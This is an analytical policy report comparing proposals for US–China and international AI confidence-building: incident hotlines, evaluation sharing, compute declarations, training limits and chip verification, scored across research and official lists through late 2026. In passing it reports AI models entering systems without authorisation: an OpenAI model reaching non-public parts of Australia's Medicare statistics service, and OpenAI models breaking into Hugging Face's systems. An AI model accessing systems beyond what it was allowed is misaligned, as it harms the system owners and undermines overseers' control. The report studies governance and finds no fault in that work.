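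Testing is the only measure that all three lists propose. Incident notices have become more prominent since the UN paper and are a central measure in Xiao's article. Provenance was one of the main proposals of the 2023 workshop, but only *Promising Topics* and Xiao still recommend it. The Brookings authors omit it because a watermark does nothing to prevent the risks they chose, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

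## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 that include compute declarations and verification

Researchers who fear that AI could cause human extinction have written proposals that depend on training limits and on ways for countries to check on each other. None of the lists for the UN or for US–China talks proposed either measure. The most detailed of the researchers' proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. It sets out 15 articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the creation of superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

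Most of the draft is arms control. It would restrict what countries may build and, as a last resort, let members attack a violator's computing hardware. But its appendices describe milder steps that governments could take first, many of which resemble measures on earlier lists.

### What the draft treaty would ban

The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. In 2023, Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ as an example of a threshold at which developers might need a licence. Biden's executive order required reports only for runs above 10²⁶.

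Some existing models exceed the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one with as much compute. The ceiling is deliberately cautious because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model.

The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the two thresholds, and when the authorities should have registered them:

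| H100 chips | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

These times assume that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, two and a half times the rate in the earlier example of 10,000 chips. For most sizes, the authorities would register a cluster at about the time it could first complete a prohibited run. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish one on the first morning, so governments would need to know about the largest sites before the treaty took effect.

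A fixed ceiling also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach now would take 3.7 × 10²² in three years. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance the most capable general AI.

Governments would enforce this ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This may be practical if only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, as Scher and colleagues estimate. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can do frontier research. But it also notes that AI will probably automate much of this research. Monitoring a few thousand people would then no longer be enough.

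### From declarations to a ban

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They think neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop developing AI. But they list steps governments could take immediately, such as setting up AI hotlines between Washington and Beijing, agreeing on tests for whether models help people make biological weapons, and telling other countries where their large data centers are.

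They also describe six stages by which the two countries could work up to the treaty, though they call this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". In stage one, the two leaders would promise not to use AI for certain purposes, and not to be the first to use it for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries would track AI chips and research, make "limited declarations" of the results, and begin developing ways to verify later agreements.

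Stage two adds secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. Once a year, each government would confidentially tell the other what its most important AI systems are for, what they can do and what hardware they run on. It would also disclose the locations and capacities of its data centers. Each would give notice before any major training run or deployment above an agreed size, much as states promised at Helsinki to give notice of military exercises.

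The negotiations would first cover limits in stage three, which includes the ban on large training runs, the transfer of chips to monitored facilities, and checks on how chips are made and used. The two countries would test the checks before relying on them. The treaty would come into force in stage four. In the last two stages, the world would use the extra time to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and then build it.

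Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would reassure anyone for long, because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. Even an honest government might miscount its chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and Beijing may not know where all of them are. In the treaty, declarations are mainly a starting point for inspectors, who would compare them with sales records, electricity use and satellite images.

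### How one country could check another

A year earlier, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, both of MIRI, had surveyed the available methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The paper considers how a government might learn where another country's AI chips are, whether anyone is using the known chips for a very large training run, and whether a model's reported test results are genuine.

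Inspectors could locate chips by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure nobody removes them. This needs no new technology, only permission to enter. Alternatively, a chip could show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since a quick answer can't have come from far away. The chip would sign its answers with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

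Checking what the chips are doing is harder. A data center could keep a register of its work and let inspectors re-run samples of it, much as Shavit proposed in 2023. Scher and Thiergart also favor restricting the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions mainly send out text. Inspectors could therefore put, say, 128 chips behind a connection too slow for training jointly with other groups, without seeing the developer's code.

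This would work much better for a high training limit than for a low one. At the speed the draft treaty assumes, 128 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations on their own in about three months.

The third goal is to confirm test results, which could be done by running the tests in a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The testers would not see the model, and the developer would not see the test questions. This would help with tests of knowledge about biological weapons, where both the model and the questions are sensitive. Early versions are close to ready, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded government.

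Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, arrange the methods in six layers:

- Security features built into AI chips would record traces of what the chips do.
- Network taps would intercept the data passing between chips, so that a trusted computer could compare it with the work the developer declared.
- Sensors would measure things such as power use, to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.
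- Whistleblower programs would protect and reward employees who report violations.
- Interviewers would question employees and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies would collect information as they already do on other weapons programs.

In principle, each layer could verify an agreement by itself, so a country that wanted to cheat would have to get past all six. Baker and colleagues think governments could use the last three soon, because they depend on people rather than new equipment. But the reliability of these layers is unknown, and a secret project with a few loyal employees may produce no whistleblowers. Countries could probably circumvent the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

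The UN has also examined the subject, although UNIDIR's 2024 list left it out. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing power would check for this notice before giving the developer access. The board considers the system technically feasible. It amounts to the advance notice in stage two of the MIRI plan, with a check added. The check would do little where a developer owns its data centers, and the board warns that developers could rent computers in another country.

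The scientists disagree most about verification equipment built into chips. Optimistic experts told the board that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists spoke of "total impossibility".

These sources mostly agree that compute is the best thing to check, but they are not independent of each other. Scher, Baker and Trager all took part in the discussion that informed the UN brief.

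### What is ready

The methods differ a great deal in how soon a government could use them:

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Exchanging chip counts and data-center locations | Possible now, but proves nothing alone |
| Visits to declared data centers | Possible now if governments allow access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Possible now, with unknown reliability |
| Satellite images | Possible now for large sites |
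| Advance notice confirmed by computing companies | Feasible, but needs new rules |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Needs a computing cluster that both sides trust |
| Network taps and power sensors | Prototypes |
| Verification built into chips | Years away, and disputed |

A country could verify a good deal today if its rival allowed intrusive inspections. Most of the unfinished technology is meant to make verification less intrusive, and governments may care more about that than about accuracy.

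Some companies have begun building verification technology. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes Amodo's pilot system for re-running AI work, which uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in the technology's success, so the published failures will probably be the most useful evidence.

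*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including the draft treaty and the two verification reports. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors. The proposals pay less attention to finding undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding them to become impractical first as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks.

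Satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit in 12 days. The research group Epoch AI has located the facilities that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

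Baker and colleagues limited their study to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Their cautious optimism therefore applies to agreements on very large training runs, not to a ban that someone could break with a hundred chips in four months.

Verification would also have to get faster during a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival countries in which AI development stops but the amount of compute continues to grow. With more chips, a secret project can catch up sooner with the level at which development stopped, so the other country has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last for 18.9 months, though the exact figure depends on the example's assumptions. The shrinking response time is a good reason to limit chip production too, or to agree in advance when a pause will end.

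### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By early August, it had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

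Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that companies wanted a neutral, government-backed way to verify a slowdown, because any company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals. The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on June 4, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

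The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. A tally in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* puts the signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at about 4% of those companies' staff. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter played down the danger. The letter's vagueness probably helped it attract signatures, but nobody can tell from it how many signatories would support compute declarations or a limit on training.

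The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, tried to turn the request into policy. IFP found some evidence that companies were getting close to automating AI research, but thought the arguments about the risks, and for pacing as the answer to them, were harder to test. Under its definition of pacing, experts would set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated research were too dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety research or to products that spread existing AI more widely. IFP does not think it is time to do this yet.

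The paper argues that better verification would let countries restrict only the most dangerous AI work. A government can easily see whether a rival has shut down a data center, but not whether the data center is training a new model or serving customers. With today's methods, countries might have to shut down data centers entirely to stop the most dangerous work.

Barely 50 people in the world work on this technology, by a count that IFP calls optimistic. IFP therefore recommends a consortium of government and industry to develop it, shared hardware for experiments, and a pilot data center that outsiders can fully verify. It also proposes a contest in which teams make mock agreements about how to use their chips, with prizes for teams that cheat without getting caught and for teams that prove someone else cheated. Separately, it recommends that intelligence agencies learn to track other countries'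 chips without those countries' cooperation.

Two of its 23 recommendations concern other countries. Recommendation 22 is for the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to develop common guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. The two governments would also start discussing which verification technologies they might use and whether to inspect each other or rely on a third party. IFP notes that American and Chinese companies both signed a set of safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

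Recommendation 23 is that countries with national AI institutes work together on the same guidelines and technologies, and include countries outside their existing network, such as China. American and Chinese companies use large numbers of chips in third countries, so the two governments could not verify an agreement entirely by themselves.

Neither recommendation calls for a government to declare its chips or limit its training runs. IFP also wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It estimates that the United States is about eight months ahead and could, in the best case, extend this lead to more than two years, which would give it more time to be careful and more leverage in negotiations. But Xiao's complaints about export controls suggest that Chinese officials may be less willing to discuss verification with a government trying to increase its lead.

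### Does trust have to come first?

MacCarthy and Schonander put gradual trust-building before any red lines or restrictions on releasing models. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written for talks planned for September, argues that the two governments can discuss pacing without trusting each other, as long as both understand the danger of losing control of AI.

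Its argument about China starts from the Communist Party's wish to stay in power, which an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten. The party probably believes it can manage Chinese developers, so it has more to fear from an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from investors. The Chinese government therefore has a selfish reason to ask what the US government is doing about the risk.

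The Center for American Progress wanted five results from the talks:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a phrase from a post by China's state broadcaster
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that countries should publish research on controlling AI
- a statement by the two presidents

None of these measures would restrict either country, so self-interest may well be enough to achieve them. The paper argues that the United States might gain from publishing safety research even if China published none, because Chinese developers could use it to make their own models safer.

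Self-interest is less likely to be enough for a limit on training. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American delegation, said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Two governments can both believe a race is dangerous and still each prefer that only the other slow down. The Center for American Progress makes a good case for putting pacing on the agenda, but neither government could tell from a shared fear whether the other was keeping its promise.

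The gradual approach has some historical support, since the Helsinki states took 11 years to move from giving notice of military exercises to allowing inspections. But any trust built in those years had not made inspections unnecessary.

With AI, there may not be 11 years to wait either. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year, it will fall by a factor of about 177,000 over that period, and an agreement that depends on counting chips will be impossible to enforce. IFP thinks the decline may be even faster, at least tenfold a year. Nobody knows whether either trend will last, but both suggest that waiting would make such an agreement harder to enforce, which MacCarthy and Schonander do not take into account.

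Another option is to develop verification while the governments still distrust each other, so that they can rely on inspections when they negotiate. Both would trust the verification equipment more if they had designed it together, but joint research might itself be dangerous.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered whether joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give a rival a chance to do damage. They assessed four areas of work for these risks and judged verification and shared protocols less risky than shared infrastructure and model evaluation.

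Verification is well suited to confidence-building because it mostly confirms what a country has already said about itself. A method for proving how much compute went into a training run, for example, doesn't help anyone train a better model. The main dangers are leaks and sabotage. Engineers may have to explain how their chips work, and inspectors may notice a data center's security arrangements. A rival could also hide a flaw in the verification equipment and later use it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in the open and paying people to find flaws.

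Evaluations are riskier because a good test of a dangerous ability can also guide someone trying to build it. Some testing techniques directly improve a model's performance, and tests of cyberattack skills may reveal sensitive information. Rivals can avoid these risks by testing for something harmless to share, such as biased answers, but the Brookings agenda mostly covers cyberattacks and weapons. By this reasoning, the exchange of test methods that MacCarthy and Schonander consider a modest first step could reveal more than joint research on verification.

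Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgment and did not compare the benefits of each area, but their paper is still a fairly good argument against leaving verification until last. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification in the Joint Verification Experiment while they were rivals, which helped arms-control negotiations. Joint research would not commit either country to a limit, so it also meets MacCarthy and Schonander's condition for the talks, that neither side should have to make concessions.

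### Scores for the draft treaty and the Institute for Progress

| Measure | Scher and colleagues | IFP |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Proposed: AI hotlines between the United States and China | Absent |
| Incident sharing | Mentioned: disclosures about emerging risks | Proposed: incident reports by companies |
| Transparency documents | Proposed: joint declarations on AI policy | Proposed: published risk frameworks and rules for model behavior |
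| Evaluation sharing | Proposed: common standards for weapons-related tests | Proposed: published test results |
| Red-teaming or table-top exercises | Mentioned: tests by an international body | Mentioned: contest to defeat verification equipment |
| Provenance | Absent | Absent |
| Limits on use | Proposed: prohibited uses; no first use of AI cyberattacks on infrastructure | Absent |
| Compute declarations | Proposed: data-center locations, chip clusters, notice of training runs | Mentioned: reported data centers as part of future agreements |
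| Training limits | Proposed: ban above 10²⁴ operations | Mentioned: pacing if research crosses a danger threshold |
| Verification or inspection | Proposed: inspections, chip tracking, monitored facilities | Proposed: new technology, intelligence, talks with China |

The limits on use in the draft treaty's column come only from the hypothetical stages. They count as "proposed" for the same reason as Horowitz and Scharre's measures, which were also presented as options and not specifically advocated.

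The score for compute declarations in the Institute for Progress (IFP) column is debatable. IFP wants AI companies to publish how they divide their compute between training, research and serving customers, which could loosely count as a declaration. But these figures would not necessarily show how many chips a company has or where they are, and they would cover only the companies that chose to take part. IFP also recommends a registry of American AI chips, but this would inform the US government, not its rivals.

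## What governments put on their own lists in late 2026

Researchers wrote all the lists scored so far, and none committed a government to anything. In autumn 2026, the United States and China agreed on two measures, and Britain proposed a set of principles for the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The official lists are much shorter than the researchers', and it takes care to work out who has agreed to what.

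### The September agreement

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for Xi Jinping's state visit. The United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). Bessent said the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency", which is the traditional reason for confidence-building. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the discussion did not include export controls on chips.

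Trump and Xi accepted the idea later that week. Each government then published its own account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
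| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Second measure | "Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "Bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two versions are so similar that officials probably agreed on the wording, apart from the name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese account doesn't use the term. This is probably harmless, though an official who took the term in its older sense, of AI far smarter than people, might conclude there were no incidents to report yet.

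Both accounts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the governments counted the New York talks as the first. The two delegations had discussed AI there, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

China's foreign ministry also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the ministry's one-page statement as "light on details". The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but it could matter for the kind of accident that worried Horowitz and Scharre in 2021. If an autonomous patrol boat fired without orders, that would be both an AI incident and a military crisis, and the two governments would need to have decided in advance which channel to use.

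### What Bessent added in November

Bessent described the plans in more detail in a November 10 speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two countries had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

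The alerts have a firmer basis than the exchange of test methods because both governments had announced the channel in September. On testing, Bessent was describing only what the United States expected from the talks, and China's public summary did not list testing as a subject (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Chinese state media also left it out when they covered the speech. Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, reported for Xinhua that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but mentioned neither testing nor alerts. These omissions don't show that Beijing objects to either measure, since the article was a short account of a gala dinner and China had already accepted the alert channel.

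Bessent's two items are close to what MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended for the talks: a comparison of testing methods and a promise to make contact if something urgent happened. Bessent proposed no restriction on building AI. Trump had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### An alert channel without rules

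Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. On November 17, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not said what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still misread a technical accident as an attack.

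A recent incident shows how hard it would be to set a threshold. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. Under a rule limited to incidents that affect American or Chinese national security, Washington might have no reason to tell Beijing about the incident. But an American model had entered a foreign government's system, apparently without anyone ordering it to. If the system had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might not have been able to tell the accident from espionage without an early warning.

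OpenAI would know about such an incident before the US government did, so a fast channel between the capitals would help only if the company told Washington quickly. The officials at each end would also need both technical knowledge and authority, a combination that Asia Society considers rare in both countries.

According to EconoTimes, each government would report serious incidents involving "its" models. That is clear enough for a model that a company runs on its own computers, but less so for one that anybody can download, as with many Chinese models. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the developer and the Chinese government might not know about it. The United States would then be the one to report the attack, and its alert could easily sound like an accusation.

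The hardest question may be what happens after an alert is sent. A government that admits to an accident reveals a weakness, and it will be less willing to admit to one if it expects the other side to exploit that weakness or respond with sanctions. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with technical information that isn't sensitive. This would make alerts safer to send but might remove the details that make them believable. Governments could also refuse to use a better channel, just as China refused the Pentagon's call in February 2023.

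### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Bessent had said the meeting would move the AI dialogue forward. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the day after the meeting that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".

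This would limit use more broadly than the November 2024 agreement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the limit in several ways during the interview. One version covered "any military decisions", which would include a drone's choice of target. He also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Under either of the last two versions, an army could let its drones choose their own targets once a general had approved the operation.

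"Involved" is also weaker than "control", which the two countries used in 2024. An officer who approves a long list of targets in a few minutes is involved in the decision, but may not control it in any useful sense.

The Chinese account is much vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua does not mention military decisions, and it presents the statement as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two presidents. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (November 28, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The public evidence for a new agreement on military AI is therefore mainly one American official's description of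 it.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue's November exchange took place. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange, and neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a session. Officials may have met privately, or they may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange. The next obvious opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

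Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Xiao had advised governments against doing this just before a meeting. The presidents still met, which slightly supports the Brookings view that safety talks can continue alongside export controls. The evidence would be stronger if the AI dialogue had visibly met too.

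In the same interview, Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still legally buy, because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was "probably many years behind". A compute declaration could confirm or correct this kind of estimate, but none of the official accounts proposes one.

### Why Lonergan calls this confidence-building

In early November, before the Shenzhen summit, Lonergan (2026) argued in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and the incident channel should be judged as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Lonergan's reasons are that they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them, and that they include no means of verification or enforcement.

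Lonergan thinks both governments face a trade-off. AI could give them large military advantages, from better intelligence analysis to autonomous vehicles, and they are competing hard for them. But both worry about AI's role in decisions on nuclear weapons. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and damage mutual trust. A measure that improves communication without slowing either side down lets them address their concern about nuclear decisions without giving up any military advantage. This would explain why they could agree on it so quickly.

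The September agreement is a confidence-building measure rather than arms control because it leaves both countries free to build whatever AI they like. Its lack of verification is a weaker reason for classifying it that way. The Stockholm measures of 1986 had compulsory inspections and were still confidence-building measures, and an AI incident channel with inspectors would be one too.

The agreement on military decisions that Bessent later described is harder to classify because it would restrict what armed forces do. It still fits better with confidence-building, since it would not limit the AI systems those forces may own. The lack of verification matters more here because each side can tell whether the other has sent an alert, but can't easily tell whether a human approved a strike.

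### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI safety. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the members to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
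- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham also offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

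The compact would mainly require openness from companies, whereas the US–China channel connects two governments. This could still reassure rival states. If a Chinese developer published a report on a serious accident, US officials could read it without waiting for the Chinese government to send an alert. But companies and governments will be less frank in public than in a confidential message, particularly about an accident that exposed a weakness in a military or intelligence system.

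The first guardrail is a goal that nobody yet knows how to reliably meet. In a letter published at Burnham's request, the AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Burnham's main fear is AI that improves itself without human direction, which also worried the AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". But none of the four guardrails limits training such systems or using AI to do AI research. A government could accept all four and still let its companies continue this work at full speed, as long as they reported incidents and admitted independent experts.

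The compact is also only a British proposal so far. The G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia would all have to accept the text. Britain plans to seek this agreement before it introduces its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Seeking agreement first may help if other governments fear that acting alone would put their companies at a disadvantage, but Britain will be asking others to accept principles that it has not yet written into a dedicated law.

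### Scores for the official lists

For the US–China agreement, "proposed" includes measures that the governments have agreed to set up. Bessent's statements are in a separate column because China has not publicly confirmed what he added.

| Measure | US and Chinese texts, September | Added by Bessent, November | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Proposed: channel for AI incidents | Nothing new | Absent |
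| Incident sharing | Proposed: same channel | Nothing new | Proposed: quick reports by developers |
| Transparency documents | Absent | Nothing new | Proposed: developers' openness about risks |
| Evaluation sharing | Absent | Proposed: best practices for testing before release | Proposed: common standards and British help with testing |
| Red-teaming or table-top exercises | Absent | Nothing new | Absent |
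| Provenance | Absent | Nothing new | Absent |
| Limits on use | Absent | Proposed: humans involved in military decisions | Absent: human control only as a general principle |
| Compute declarations | Absent | Nothing new | Absent |
| Training limits | Absent | Nothing new | Absent |
| Verification or inspection | Absent | Nothing new | Proposed: independent experts check developers |

The hotline and incident sharing both score "proposed" in the first column because of one sentence about one channel. The verification score in the last column is more debatable. Independent experts would check what companies do, which meets the definition of one party checking another. But the compact gives governments no way to check on each other, so a reader who counts only checks between states would score verification as "absent".

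## Which measures recur across the lists

Eight of the nine scored lists propose some form of evaluation sharing, which makes it the most common of the ten measures. Compute declarations and training limits are the rarest, with one list each. In the table, P means proposed, M means mentioned and a dash means absent. The last column counts the lists that propose a measure and, in brackets, those that either propose or mention it.

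| Measure | Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Shoker and colleagues, 2023 | Puscas, 2024 | Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 | MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026 | IFP, 2026 | US and China, Sept. 2026 | Manchester Compact, Nov. 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | P | P | M | – | P | M | – | P | – | 4 (6) |
| Incident sharing | P | P | M | – | M | P | P | P | P | 6 (8) |
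| Transparency documents | P | P | P | M | P | – | P | – | P | 6 (7) |
| Evaluation sharing | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | – | P | 8 (8) |
| Red-teaming or table-top exercises | – | P | P | M | M | M | M | – | – | 2 (6) |
| Provenance | – | P | – | P | – | – | – | – | – | 2 (2) |
| Limits on use | P | – | P | M | P | M | – | – | – | 3 (5) |
| Compute declarations | – | – | – | M | P | – | M | – | – | 1 (3) |
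| Training limits | – | – | – | – | P | – | M | – | – | 1 (2) |
| Verification or inspection | M | M | M | – | P | – | P | – | P | 3 (6) |

The table has no column for Bessent's unconfirmed additions of November 2026. If they were counted as part of the US–China agreement, all nine lists would include evaluation sharing and four would include limits on use.

Counting mentions as proposals changes the middle of the ranking considerably. Verification rises from three lists to six, level with hotlines and red-teaming. But the three extra lists mostly refer to inspections and treaties in other fields, so the higher figure overstates interest in AI verification. Provenance stays at two, so more lists mention compute declarations than watermarks.

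Some counts also depend on generous scores. Incident sharing is counted in six lists, but the count would fall to four without the doubtful scores for Horowitz and Scharre and for MacCarthy and Schonander.

The United States and China are the only rival governments to have agreed on one of these lists, and theirs is the only list that omits evaluation sharing. They began with a channel for incidents, perhaps because a channel is easy to announce and reveals nothing until somebody uses it. One agreement is too few to establish a pattern, but it suggests that governments won't necessarily start with the measure researchers recommend most often.

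### One name, several measures

Four of the lists propose a hotline, but not all for the same purpose. Horowitz and Scharre wanted officers to be able to ask whether anyone had ordered an autonomous vehicle's latest action. The US–China channel is for "AI incidents", which could include a failure in a company's test environment with no armed forces involved. The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* calls the channel "nuclear-hotline-style", while Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call it an "incident line" in *Before the first AI crisis*.

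A hotline for military crises needs to reach someone with the authority to hold back forces, but for a model failure, a written message to a technical expert may be enough. The original hotline between Washington and Moscow also carried text, over telegraph circuits, and Puscas notes that the two governments used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

Military lines also tend to go unused when relations are bad. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, China left the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries unused during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023, though it never formally suspended the link. A line between technical agencies might be more likely to stay in use during such disputes, but there is no experience with one for AI yet.

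Evaluation sharing can mean sharing methods, tests, or results. A government that describes its methods shows how careful it is. If it shares its test questions, others can run the same test, but they also learn which dangers it has considered. Results show what a particular model can do.

Evaluation sharing is the most popular measure, proposed in eight lists. Six of them mainly propose sharing methods or common standards, the least revealing form of the measure. In the other two, Shoker and colleagues wanted companies to share test sets, and IFP wants them to publish results.

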